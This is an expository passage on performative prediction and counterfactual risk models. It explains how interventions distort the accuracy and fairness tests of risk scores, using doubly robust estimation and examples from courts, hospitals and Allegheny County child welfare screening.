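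The difference is tiny here, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that under suitable conditions stable and optimal models are always close together. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that they can be far apart when those conditions don't hold. Stability is also much easier to confirm than optimality. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) notes that an analyst can check whether a model is stable with the data from one deployment, but to certify that it is optimal, the analyst must compare it with every alternative on the data that each would produce.

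For the court, the score with the lowest performative risk is exactly 30%. It is the lowest score that still triggers help, so it is as close as the court can get to the resulting 12% without stopping the help. It matches neither the defendants' risk with help nor their risk without it.

Both definitions concern only accuracy, so a model can meet them and still lead to terrible outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that charges more interest to applicants with a high predicted risk of default, which makes them more likely to default. In an extreme version, the bank predicts a 100% risk for everyone and sets a rate so high that nobody can repay. Every customer then defaults, so the predictions are all correct and the model is both stable and optimal.

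### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions

A high score in the court's second year is *self-defeating* because it leads to help that prevents most of the missed hearings. The bank's high score is *self-fulfilling*. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) finds both patterns in hospitals. A high predicted chance of readmission may prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital. A high predicted chance of death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies and the records appear to confirm the prediction.

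Self-fulfilling predictions can do harm while standard tests of accuracy show an improvement. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) give the example of radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. Radiotherapy has side effects, so a hospital that has been treating everyone decides to give it only to the patients with the best chance of surviving six months. Its model predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

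In an invented example, 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without treatment. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with treatment and 20 without. Under the new policy, 20 more patients therefore die within six months. The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting as half. The model's AUC rises from 0.60 under the old policy to 0.71 under the new one, because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened.

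Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC implies in a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one.

| Treated before | Treated with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | High-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone | High-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
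| Everyone | Low-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the last row, where a hospital that monitored only the AUC would keep a harmful policy. In the top row, such a hospital might abandon a good policy.

They also ran simulations over a range of plausible treatment effects, keeping only treatments that help on average, since regulators seldom approve any others. Some policies still harmed patients while the AUC rose, sometimes by more than 0.1. This did not require large differences between patients in how well the treatment worked. The problem can therefore arise under ordinary conditions, though the simulations do not measure how often it has arisen in real hospitals. Some doctors do use scores in the way that creates the danger. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment.

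Calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, can worsen whether a score does harm or good. The radiotherapy model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of those patients now survive, so a calibration check would reveal the mismatch. The court's first score is also badly calibrated after deployment, because it predicted a rate of 42% and the help brought it down to 12%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, deploying it did not change the outcome rates it predicts. The same prediction matches the old and new rates, so the two are equal, and either treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment had no effect.

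They conclude that hospitals should monitor treatment decisions and patient outcomes, not just predictive performance. Before-and-after comparisons can reflect the effects of other changes at the same time, so they recommend trials that randomly choose which caregivers have access to the model.

### What a counterfactual target solves

In the court and the hospital, the score changes what happens to people but does not change their recorded features. Researchers call this *outcome performativity*. Boeken and colleagues express it by splitting the distribution into two parts, only one of which depends on the model:

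P(X, Y | θ) = P(Y | X, θ) · P(X)

If the score affects the outcome *only* by changing the decision D, a counterfactual target does not depend on θ. The score changes how many people receive help, but not how likely each person would be to miss a hearing without help. Suppose the analyst trains each year's model on the defendants who received no help. In the first year, 400 of 800 miss their hearings, and in the second, about 25 of 50 do. The estimate is about 50% in both years, so the court keeps helping and the loop does not start.

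The counterfactual score is a poor forecast of the court's records, where only 12% of defendants now miss their hearings. Its performative risk, measured by squared error, is 0.25, compared with 0.138 for the score of 30%. The lower risk is not a reason to prefer 30%, because the counterfactual score estimates the chance of a missed hearing without help, and the court's help has prevented most of those missed hearings. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a similar case in US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then give them extra support in the hope that the predictions turn out wrong.

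### Fewer cases to learn from

The score's success still makes the counterfactual model less precise. The model estimates baseline risk from people who did not receive the intervention, and in the example they fall from 80% of the group to 5%. The standard error of a rate p estimated from n people is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 50%, it is 1.8 percentage points for 800 people and 7.1 for 50, four times as large. To regain the earlier precision, the court would need records of 16,000 defendants instead of 1,000. If staff reached everyone, positivity would fail, and the court could not estimate baseline risk from these records, however many it had.

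The remaining 50 may also be unusual. Once the court helps most people, those it doesn't help may be people whose relatives have promised to drive them. If nobody recorded those promises, exchangeability fails, the model underestimates baseline risk, and the court may still withdraw its help.

Liley and colleagues suggest a hold-out set, a randomly chosen group for whom nobody calculates a score, so that staff treat them as they did before. If the court held out 100 of its 1,000 defendants and helped 20 of them by lottery, 80 people in the hold-out set and 45 of the rest would go without help. The standard error would fall from 7.1 to 4.5 points. However, there would be about 30 more missed hearings, because 42 of the 100 people in the hold-out set would miss theirs instead of 12. Liley and colleagues acknowledge that withholding a useful score from people to get better data is ethically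 difficult.

Boeken and colleagues propose a method in which the decision-maker sees the score in every case. A judge or doctor first looks at the case without the score and writes down a provisional decision, then sees the score and makes the final one. The analyst uses the provisional decisions to learn what people would have done without a score, and the outcomes of the final decisions to learn how each kind of decision turns out. In the court, provisional decisions would assign help to 20% of defendants, so the estimate would be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. Boeken and colleagues prove that an analyst cannot calculate this figure from only the features and outcomes collected while the score is in use. Their method also requires the analyst to record everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome.

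They call the result a baseline, but it is the risk under the court's old practice, not the risk without help. It is the right quantity for deciding whether the score has been worth having. The shortage of data remains, though, because the 50% in the calculation comes from the few people who went without help.

Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, prove a more general version of the trade-off between changing a population and learning about it. They illustrate it with German employment records from 1975 to 2017 and a scheme in which job centres give job training to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment. They derive a limit on how far a model's error on the sample it learned from can understate its error in the whole population. The limit loosens as job centres assign more people to job training. It is a worst-case guarantee,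 so the actual gap between the two errors may be much smaller.

### When baseline risk itself changes

A counterfactual target protects against changes in how often people receive the intervention, but not against changes in the people being assessed or in what happens to those who don't receive it.

Some people will change the features a score uses once they know how it works. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention bank customers who alter their payment patterns, and a family that buys books because a model uses the number of books at home to identify promising students. Fybish and Susnjak imagine patients who exaggerate their symptoms to qualify for follow-up care.

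Suppose 1,000 defendants tell the court that they have no car, and their baseline risk of missing a hearing without help is 50%. Another 1,000 say they have cars, and their baseline risk is 20%. Defendants then learn that people without cars receive rides, and 500 of the car owners start to say that they have none. The no-car group now contains 1,500 people. Without help, 500 of the original members and 100 of the new ones would miss a hearing, so the group's baseline risk is 40%. No individual defendant's baseline risk has changed, but E[Y(0)|X] has, because some of the people who report having no car now own one.

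A score can also affect people directly. A defendant who hears that a computer has labelled him high-risk might become discouraged and fail to appear, even if the court does nothing else. His outcome without help would then depend on the score, so Y(0) would need a second index for the score he received. Retraining on the unhelped cases would no longer be enough to break the feedback loop.

Reforms can change baseline risk even when no one reacts to a score. In *Danger Ahead*, Koepke and Robinson (2018) warned of "zombie predictions" in pretrial release. A court may adopt a score as part of a wider reform that also introduces text-message reminders or help with transport. These measures make people more likely to appear in court, but the score is based on cases from before the reform, so it still predicts the older, higher risk. Judges may then detain people, or impose strict conditions on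 them, because of a risk that the reform has already reduced.

Their argument applies to counterfactual models too. Suppose the court starts sending reminders to everyone, and the risk for people who get no other help falls from 50% to 35%. A model trained on earlier cases will still estimate 50%, however carefully the analyst adjusted for past decisions. The theory of performative prediction does not cover this case, because it assumes that a given model produces the same data no matter when an institution uses it.

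Retraining on recent cases leaves the analyst with little data, because the score has made recent cases without help scarce. The analyst can use 800 cases from before the reform or 50 from after it, which give a less precise estimate. With the figures above, the estimate from the old cases is 15 points too high and the estimate from the new cases has a standard error of 6.7 points, so the new cases are the better choice. If the reform had changed baseline risk by less than about seven points, the old cases would usually have given the closer estimate.

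Liley and colleagues point out that an old model may have become inaccurate because the world has changed or because interventions have worked, and the records are often not enough to tell which. If missed hearings fall from 42% to 12%, the cause might be better reminders for everyone or rides for the people with high scores. The court can safely stop the rides only if the reminders caused the drop.

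### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

An institution may not know whether its predictions affect outcomes. To find out, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning each case a prediction of 0 or 1 at random, then comparing the outcomes of the two groups with a standard significance test. Because the assignment is random, any difference beyond chance must come from the predictions. Comparing people with high and low scores would not answer the question, because their outcomes would differ even if nobody looked at the scores. Gower-Winter and Krempl intend the test for use before deployment, while the institution is still collecting its training data.

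They also derive how many cases the test needs. If the bad outcome occurs at rate α₀ after a prediction of 0 and α₁ after a prediction of 1, the number in each group is

N = 3.84 · [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

where 3.84 is the cut-off for significance at the 5% level. In a court that followed its threshold rule, a low prediction would lead to 50% missed hearings and a high one to 12%, so about a dozen defendants in each group would do. In a court that mostly ignored the score, the rates might be 42% and 40%, and it would take about 4,600. Even these figures are on the low side. The formula sets the expected test result equal to the cut-off, which gives only about an even chance of detecting the effect; an 80% chance would take roughly twice as many cases.

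Gower-Winter and Krempl checked their formulas on six public datasets to which they had added artificial effects. They also used real data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion website that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but had no detectable effect in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that tests on samples of 100,000 detected it only 52% of the time. An item's position on a page only loosely resembles a prediction about a person, but they chose this example because they knew of no dataset made to study the question.

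Running the test in a court or hospital would mean giving some people scores unrelated to their risk, which would often be unacceptable. The test can also miss effects that cancel out. If a high score helped half the defendants and harmed the other half equally, the overall rates would match. A positive result doesn't show whether the predictions had their effect through the decision D or through people's reactions to the score. A counterfactual model can account for only the first, and only if its assumptions hold.

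## Measuring accuracy when the relevant outcome was not observed

A court's help prevents many missed hearings, so an accurate estimate of the risk without help looks too high when compared with the court's records. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) describes the same effect in hospitals. To measure the estimate's accuracy, an analyst has to compare it with Y(0), the outcome without the intervention, which is unknown for everyone who received the intervention.

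Researchers who predicted risk under a stated treatment often did not assess how well their predictions performed. *Prediction Under Interventions* cites a review of 13 such studies, none of which included this assessment.

### Accuracy in terms of Y(0)

Many measures of accuracy start from a threshold. The institution flags every case that scores above it. Write Ŷ = 1 for a flagged case and Ŷ = 0 for any other. Coston and colleagues keep the standard definitions but put Y(0) in place of the observed outcome Y:

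true positive rate = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y(0) = 1)

false positive rate = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y(0) = 0)

precision = P(Y(0) = 1 | Ŷ = 1)

In the court example, the true positive rate (or recall) is the share flagged among people who would miss their hearing without help. The false positive rate is the share flagged among people who would turn up without help. Precision is the share of flagged people who would miss their hearing without help.

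Calibration concerns the score itself, s(X), with no threshold. For any band of scores from r₁ to r₂, a well-calibrated model satisfies

E[Y(0) | r₁ ≤ s(X) ≤ r₂] ≈ (r₁ + r₂)/2

so about 25% of the people with scores between 20% and 30% would miss their hearing if nobody helped them.

The new definitions classify a defendant differently when an intervention succeeds. Suppose the score flags a defendant, the court gives him a ride, and he appears at a hearing he would otherwise have missed. He is a false positive under the standard definitions but a true positive under the new ones, which use Y(0), his outcome without the ride.

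These measures suit an institution that wants to intervene in the riskiest cases. Coston and colleagues suggest other measures, such as the correlation between two rankings, for an institution that wants to reach the people who would benefit most.

### Why the two usual tests fail

Analysts have usually tested models against either the observed outcomes of all cases or the outcomes of only those cases that received the baseline decision. Groups F and G from the court example illustrate the problem with both tests. Each group has 1,000 people. Without help, 500 people in F and 250 in G would miss court. The court helped 80% of F and 10% of G. Suppose one model flags everyone in F and another flags everyone in G.

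| | True value | Tested on observed outcomes | Tested on people without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that flags F: true positive rate | 67% | 44% | 31% |
| Model that flags F: false positive rate | 40% | 52% | 13% |
| Model that flags F: precision | 50% | 18% | 50% |
| Model that flags G: true positive rate | 33% | 56% | 69% |
| Model that flags G: false positive rate | 60% | 48% | 87% |
| Model that flags G: precision | 25% | 23% | 25% |

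The model that flags F is better on all three measures but looks worse on them when tested against observed outcomes. The court's help prevented 320 missed hearings in F, each of which this test counts as a false alarm. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, call this error *outcome bias*.

Testing only on people who received no help avoids outcome bias, since their recorded outcomes are Y(0). But it leaves 200 people from F and 900 from G, so most of the test set comes from G. The model that flags F then seems to find only 31% of the people who would miss court, when it really finds 67%. Chen and colleagues call this *selection bias*. Measured precision is correct here only because each model flags a single group and the court chose whom to help within each group by lottery. If a model flagged a mixture of people with different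 chances of receiving help, its measured precision would usually be wrong too.

Selection bias can make a model look better or worse than it is. Coston and colleagues point out that screeners are more likely to investigate a family when the alleged perpetrator has a history of abuse. The county also holds more information about such families, so a model may rank them more accurately than it ranks families with little history. Testing the model only on uninvestigated families would then underestimate its accuracy. In simulations for *Prediction Under Interventions*, by contrast, testing only on people who never started treatment exaggerated how well a model ranked them. The same test made a correct model seem badly calibrated and less accurate overall than giving everybody the average risk.

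The paper that reported those simulations also tested two models on records of 43,190 people who joined the US waiting list for a liver transplant. One predicted the risk of dying, or of becoming too ill to stay on the list, within three years if the patient never received a transplant. The other predicted the same risk if the patient received one immediately. The average predictions were 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. The paper measured ranking with the c-index, the chance that, of two patients, the model gives the higher risk to the one who dies or leaves the list sooner. After correction for selection, the c-index was 0.749 without a transplant and 0.561 with one, where guessing would give 0.5. The information doctors had was therefore a fair guide to who would do badly on the list but a poor guide to who would do badly after surgery, a difference that a single accuracy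 figure would have hidden.

### Building the doubly robust estimate

To measure accuracy on everyone, an analyst needs an estimate of Y(0) that covers the people who received the intervention. Let m(X) be an outcome model's estimate of baseline risk, fitted to past cases without the intervention, and let q(X) be an estimate of the propensity π(X). There are two simple ways to estimate the average of Y(0) over n cases. The *plug-in* estimate averages the outcome model's predictions for all of them:

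(1/n) Σ m(Xᵢ)

The *weighting* estimate uses the recorded outcomes of untreated cases, and gives more weight to the kinds of case that usually received the intervention:

(1/n) Σ [(1 − Dᵢ)/(1 − q(Xᵢ))] · Yᵢ

The plug-in estimate is wrong if the outcome model is wrong, and the weighting estimate is wrong if the propensity model is wrong. Coston and colleagues combine them into a *doubly robust estimator*, which starts from the prediction and adds a weighted correction:

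(1/n) Σ φᵢ, where φᵢ = m(Xᵢ) + [(1 − Dᵢ)/(1 − q(Xᵢ))] · (Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ))

The term Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ) is the outcome model's error on an untreated case. The analyst cannot observe this error for treated cases, so each untreated case represents similar treated cases.

Take cases with a predicted risk of 0.30 and a propensity of 0.6. Only 40% of them go untreated, so each untreated case gets a weight of 1/0.4 = 2.5. The possible values of φ are:

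- untreated, bad outcome: 0.30 + 2.5 × (1 − 0.30) = 2.05
- untreated, no bad outcome: 0.30 + 2.5 × (0 − 0.30) = −0.45
- treated, whatever the outcome: 0.30

The values 205% and −45% are useful because they average correctly across cases, though neither is meaningful as one person's risk. Among 1,000 such cases, the 600 treated ones contribute 600 × 0.30 = 180. If the prediction is right, 120 of the 400 untreated cases have the bad outcome and contribute 120 × 2.05 = 246, while the other 280 contribute 280 × (−0.45) = −126. The total is 300, for an average of 0.30.

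Now suppose the prediction is wrong and the true baseline risk is 50%. Then 200 of the 400 untreated cases have the bad outcome, and the total becomes 180 + 410 − 90 = 500. The average is 0.50, so the correction exactly offsets the outcome model's error. In the next table, the estimates stay at 30% and 60% while the true values vary.

| True baseline risk | True propensity | Plug-in | Weighting | Doubly robust |
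|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 60% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 20% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| 50% | 55% | 30% | 56% | 52.5% |
| 50% | 20% | 30% | 100% | 70% |

The doubly robust estimate is right whenever either model is right. When both are wrong, its error for cases with features X is

(m − b)(π − q)/(1 − q)

where b is the true baseline risk. The two models' errors multiply. An outcome model that is 20 points too low and a propensity model that is 5 points too high produce an error of only 2.5 points. If both are badly wrong, the method offers no such protection, and in the last row it misses by as much as the plug-in estimate does.

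*Semiparametric doubly robust targeted double machine learning* (2022), a review of such estimators, derives the same product of errors in general form and explains why it matters for machine learning. Flexible models need many cases to become accurate, so with 10,000 cases each might still be off by about 0.1. The product of two such errors is about 0.01, comparable to the random error in an average of 10,000 cases, whereas the plug-in estimate would keep the full error of 0.1.

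Weighting does not add information. For 1,000 cases exactly like those above, the doubly robust estimate has a standard error of 2.3 points, the same as the plain average of the 400 untreated outcomes. When cases differ, the doubly robust estimate is better because it gives each kind its proper share, but it becomes erratic when few cases of some kind go untreated. With a propensity of 0.95 instead of 0.6, a single untreated case with the bad outcome would contribute 14.3. A court that helps nearly everyone with a high score will therefore find it hard both to test the score and to retrain it.

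The analyst can now compute each measure by using φ in place of the unknown Y(0):

true positive rate = Σ Ŷᵢφᵢ / Σ φᵢ

false positive rate = Σ Ŷᵢ(1 − φᵢ) / Σ (1 − φᵢ)

precision = Σ Ŷᵢφᵢ / Σ Ŷᵢ

To measure calibration, the analyst averages φ over the cases in each score band. In the court example, φ sums to 500 in group F and 250 in group G, which gives the true values in the first table.

This test works for any score, including an observational one, because Ŷ comes from the score under test, while m and q are used only to estimate Y(0). The correction matters most when the score under test is m itself. With the plug-in part alone, the analyst would compare m with itself, and m would look perfectly calibrated however bad it was. The weighted mistakes add recorded outcomes to the comparison.

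A score can also be right on average within a band but too high for some people and too low for others. Neher and Wolfson search for such groups by averaging φ − s(X) over different kinds of patient. Their algorithm repeatedly splits the patients on the feature with the strongest statistical evidence of a mismatch, so nobody has to name the groups in advance. They applied it to six models of the risk of death, fitted to data from a large trial of heart-attack patients. The mismatch consistently varied with age, sex, blood pressure and Killip class, a grade of heart failure.

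### Keeping a case out of its own estimate

Analysts usually fit m and q with flexible methods, which can pick up chance patterns in the training data. If the analyst then computes φ for those same cases, the correction can fail. For example, if the outcome model fits its training data perfectly, m(Xᵢ) equals the recorded outcome Yᵢ for every untreated case. Every Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ) is then zero and the correction disappears, so the estimate equals the plug-in estimate even if the model's predictions for treated cases are terrible.

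The 2022 review calls this reuse of data "double-dipping". Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, call the resulting distortion *overfitting bias*. The standard remedy is *cross-fitting*. With five parts, for example, it works like this:

1. Divide the cases at random into five parts.
2. Set one part aside and fit m and q on the other four.
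3. Use those models to compute φ for the part set aside.
4. Repeat until every part has had its turn, then average φ over all the cases.

The final average includes every case, but no case influences its own m or q. Fitting the models on one half of the data and computing φ on the other would also avoid the bias, but the average would then include only half as many cases.

A cross-fitted estimate depends slightly on the random division of the data, and Ahrens and colleagues recommend checking how much. They also found that equally reasonable machine-learning methods for m and q can lead to substantively different conclusions. An analyst who reports one doubly robust estimate from one pair of models may therefore make the result look more certain than it is.

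### Simulations with a known answer

Nobody can check these methods on real records alone, because the true Y(0) is missing. Coston and colleagues therefore began with their 100,000 artificial cases, for which they had generated both potential outcomes. Each case has a number z, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and belongs to one of two groups of about equal size. With σ for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, the set-up is

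baseline risk = σ(z − 0.5)

risk with the intervention = 0.1 × σ(z − 0.5)

propensity = σ(z − 0.5 + 1.6A)

where A is 1 in one group and 0 in the other. Riskier cases are more likely to receive the intervention, and so are members of group A = 1, where 71% receive it compared with 40% in the other group. Overall, the intervention cuts the average outcome from 0.40 to 0.17.

The intervention can hide large differences in baseline risk. In group A = 1, a case with z = 1.5 has a baseline risk of 73%, and a case with z = −0.5 has a baseline risk of 27%. The riskier case has a 93% chance of receiving the intervention and the safer one a 65% chance, so their observed risks are 12% and 11%. Judged on observed outcomes, a model that correctly put these cases 46 points apart would seem to be separating cases with almost the same risk.

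Coston and colleagues found that the counterfactual model was better than the observational model when they tested both against the true Y(0), although the observational model appeared better against observed outcomes. The doubly robust test came closest to the true results, and the test on untreated cases alone gave inaccurate curves. The choice of test matters more when the intervention is more effective. When the researchers weakened the intervention so that it halved the risk instead of cutting it by 90%, the two models ranked cases about equally well, though the counterfactual model was still better calibrated.

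The experiment tested the doubly robust method under favorable conditions, because Coston and colleagues fitted m and q by logistic regression, the same form they had used to generate the data. Both models were therefore correctly specified, and either the plug-in or the weighting method would have worked alone.

Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, tested more difficult conditions. They first confirmed that the wrong model can appear more accurate when judged on observed outcomes. In 10,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 people each, an ordinary model had an average squared error of 2.9 on observed outcomes, while a model of the outcome without treatment had an error of 5.5. In an untreated population, the models' true errors were 3.6 and 1.0 respectively.

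They then simulated a yes-or-no outcome and deliberately left necessary terms out of the outcome model or the propensity model. The true AUC of the score under test was 0.784, and a test on observed outcomes put it at 0.742. The other methods gave these averages:

| Method | Both models right | Propensity model wrong | Outcome model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model only | 0.783 | 0.783 | 0.777 |
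| Weighting only | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.782 |
| Doubly robust | 0.783 | 0.782 | 0.783 |

The doubly robust estimate had little bias when one of the models was wrong. When both were wrong, it was biased as well, though replacing both with more flexible models brought it back to 0.784. But when the outcome model was wrong, the doubly robust estimate varied from one dataset to the next about 1.6 times as much as the estimate that relied on that model alone. The bias it removed was only 0.007, much smaller than this variation, so in a single study of that size the biased method would often have been closer to the true value.

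Boyer and colleagues also analysed 4,149 adults from six US communities who had no history of heart disease or statin use. They wanted to test predictions of the ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke if nobody started statins. They compared an ordinary model with one fitted to estimate that risk. Lower squared error is better:

| Test | Ordinary model | Model of risk without statins |
|---|---|---|
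| Observed outcomes | 0.069 | 0.072 |
| Outcome model only | 0.086 | 0.085 |
| Weighting only | 0.109 | 0.099 |
| Doubly robust | 0.090 | 0.087 |

The ordinary model again scores better on observed outcomes, while the other model scores better on the three tests that estimate Y(0). The evidence is weaker than in the simulations, because the two models' doubly robust estimates differ by only 0.003, which is less than the standard error of either. If the outcome and propensity models behind the last three rows are right, those rows should differ only by chance. Boyer and colleagues conclude from the rows' disagreement that one or both of these models may be wrong. An analyst can easily run all three tests as a check without knowing Y(0), although agreement would not prove that the models were right.

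### The Allegheny County study

Coston and colleagues then turned to real decisions, using the 30,000 or so calls from Allegheny County. Each call had more than 1,000 features, including the types of allegation, the call worker's ratings of risk and danger, and county demographic, criminal justice, child welfare and behavioural health records on everyone associated with the call. The baseline decision was to screen the call out without an investigation, and the bad outcome was a repeat report, or *re-referral*, within six months.

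They trained an observational model on all the calls and a counterfactual model on only the calls that screeners had screened out. They used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, for both of these models and for the propensity model. Each of the three tests led to a different conclusion.

| Test | Ranking of cases | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Observed outcomes | Observational model better | Observational model good; counterfactual model too high |
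| Screened-out calls only | About equal | About equal |
| Doubly robust | Counterfactual model better | Counterfactual model good; observational model too low |

This pattern is what we would expect if investigations reduce re-referrals. The observational model looked as good as the other model on screened-out calls alone because that test left out the calls it handled badly. Its ranking became clearly worse when the doubly robust test included the investigated families.

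The doubly robust result still depends on estimates of Y(0), so Coston and colleagues looked for evidence that did not. They used three successive decisions by social workers: whether to investigate a family, offer it services, and place a child outside the home. If social workers judge risk competently, the children they place should tend to have the highest baseline risk, followed by children in families offered services, then those in other investigated families, and finally those in families screened out.

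The counterfactual model's scores followed this order. The observational model classified more cases as high-risk among the screened-out families than in any other group. A county that relied on the observational model would tend to turn away the kind of family whose risk its services had reduced.

Screeners at the time investigated about half of all calls. If the county had instead investigated the half with the highest scores, the counterfactual model would have caught 73% of the very serious cases in which social workers later placed a child. The observational model would have caught just over half of them, little better than choosing calls at random. The gap between the models was even wider for families who accepted services.

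The AUC, here for ranking cases that ended in placement or services above those that did not, tells a similar story.

| Later decision | Observational model | Counterfactual model |
|---|---|---|
| Placement outside the home | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Services | 0.40 | 0.63 |

A model with no information would score 0.50. The observational model scored 0.40, which means it tended to rank families that received services below the others. A model would rank them this way if it had learned from the low re-referral rates of families after they received services.

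### What the checks cannot establish

The doubly robust test and the counterfactual model depend on the same assumption, so the test cannot detect when that assumption fails. When the clerk in the earlier example gave out rides for unrecorded reasons, the records implied a baseline risk of 20% instead of 50%. A model that predicted 20% would pass the doubly robust calibration test, because those reasons distort the test's estimate of Y(0) in the same way. Correctly estimating either the outcome or the propensity given X does not help when X omits something important.

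In Allegheny County, the call itself is the obvious candidate for a missing feature. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes how call workers use both the caller's account and administrative records to decide. The study's data represent that account through categories and ratings. A worker who hears something alarming will probably record a higher danger rating, which makes exchangeability more believable. But if two calls have the same ratings and the worker investigates one because of what the caller said, the remaining difference in risk will bias both the model and the test. Analysts can bound this error only by making further assumptions about how large it might be.

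Weighting can still reduce bias when its assumptions fail. *Prediction Under Interventions* includes simulations that deliberately break the assumptions behind its weighting method. The resulting estimates were biased, more so for calibration than for ranking, but in 58 of 64 comparisons they were less biased than estimates based only on people who had followed the treatment plan.

The comparison with social workers does not require an estimate of Y(0), but it works only if the workers are good judges of risk. If they overreact to a family's past contact with the county, and past contact also makes neighbours or teachers quicker to report the family again, a model's scores could match the workers' judgments without measuring danger to the child. The placement figures also leave out children who needed to leave home but whose families nobody investigated. The 73% comes from social workers'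 decisions, which can be mistaken.

Placement also reflects risk under D = 1, whereas the counterfactual model estimates the chance of re-referral under D = 0. Coston and colleagues assume that the two share causes. *AI Mismatches* (2025) adds that foster care placement is a proxy for long-term maltreatment, while hotline workers focus on whether a child is safe now. The AUC of 0.62 is therefore moderate evidence that the counterfactual model captures something about serious risk, but it does not measure how accurate the model's percentages are.

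It also doesn't show how well the county's own tool works. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that the tool was trained on placements, and a model trained on placement could well predict placement better than one trained on re-referral.

### Testing on a randomised control group

An institution can get firmer evidence by choosing at random who goes without the intervention. Sometimes this is also the only fair way to test a model. According to Chen and colleagues, hospitals often use a fixed rule to decide which patients get extra support after discharge, such as a score above 10 on the LACE index, a measure of readmission risk. Every patient above 10 then gets support, so reweighting the unsupported patients cannot make them represent those above 10. A strong recommendation can have nearly the same effect as a fixed rule. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*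 reports that Allegheny County's guidelines strongly encouraged investigation of the highest-scoring calls.

The hospital could pause the support and record what happens, but its support team would be idle. In a randomised trial, the team keeps working, and the control group provides Y(0) for a representative sample. An analyst can then test a model on that group with the ordinary formulas, without assuming that the records explain past decisions.

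But this test leaves out everyone in the treatment group, often half of an expensive trial. Chen and colleagues include them by estimating each treated patient's baseline risk from the control group. A treated patient with a baseline risk of 0.30 then counts partly as someone who would have returned to hospital without support and partly as someone who would not, in proportions based on 0.30 and 0.70. They make a second estimate from the treated patients' recorded outcomes, corrected for the estimated effect of the support, and average the two. In experiments on artificial data and two real datasets, selecting the better candidate model was more reliable with this method than with the control group alone.

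Randomisation is easy to defend when the intervention is a phone call after discharge and the hospital cannot call everyone. But a county could not justify leaving randomly chosen reports of serious abuse uninvestigated, so any estimate of a model's accuracy on those reports will still depend on how fully the records explain the screeners' decisions.

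## Fairness measured on outcomes without intervention

Fairness tests usually compare a score's errors across groups, such as men and women. Whether a flag was an error depends on the outcome the analyst compares it with, so past decisions that altered outcomes can distort fairness tests as well as measures of accuracy.

Coston and colleagues illustrate this with a school where teachers want to find the pupils who would fail an exam without a tutor. Everyone who has a tutor passes, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Suppose a score perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor. Some of the boys it flags then pass because they had one. These boys count as false positives when the score is judged on exam results, and no girl does, so the score looks biased against boys even though all its predictions were correct. The same apparent bias arises in a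 second classroom, where boys and girls have equal access to a tutor but the lessons help only boys.

In the Allegheny County data, the counterfactual model seemed poorly calibrated by race when judged on recorded re-referrals. Screeners had investigated Black families more often, and the investigations had lowered those families' recorded risk. The same model was well calibrated for both Black and white families in the doubly robust test.

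### A different decision or a different person

The term *counterfactual fairness* already refers to a different idea, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. They call a decision fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another race or sex. Coston and colleagues instead ask what would have happened to the same person after a different decision. The labels are easy to confuse. "Counterfactual equalized odds", defined below, is based on a hypothetical change of decision, while "individual equalized counterfactual odds", a criterion described in *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), is based on a hypothetical change of group.

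Imagining a change of race is difficult because race may have affected a person's schooling, income and arrest record. An analyst would need a causal model of all those effects, or would have to leave out the features that race influences. Coston and colleagues point out that leaving them out would exclude important predictors such as prior history. They also think this approach can harm the people it should protect. For example, a girl may be likely to fail because her parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. A school that treats her as though she had been a boy all along may conclude that she needs no tutor.

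Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, found a more extreme result for a college that knows only its applicants' race and test scores. If a change of race could have turned any test score into any other, a counterfactually fair college must admit every applicant with the same probability. The result does not hold if a change of race would add a fixed number of points to everyone's score, but they consider that unlikely.

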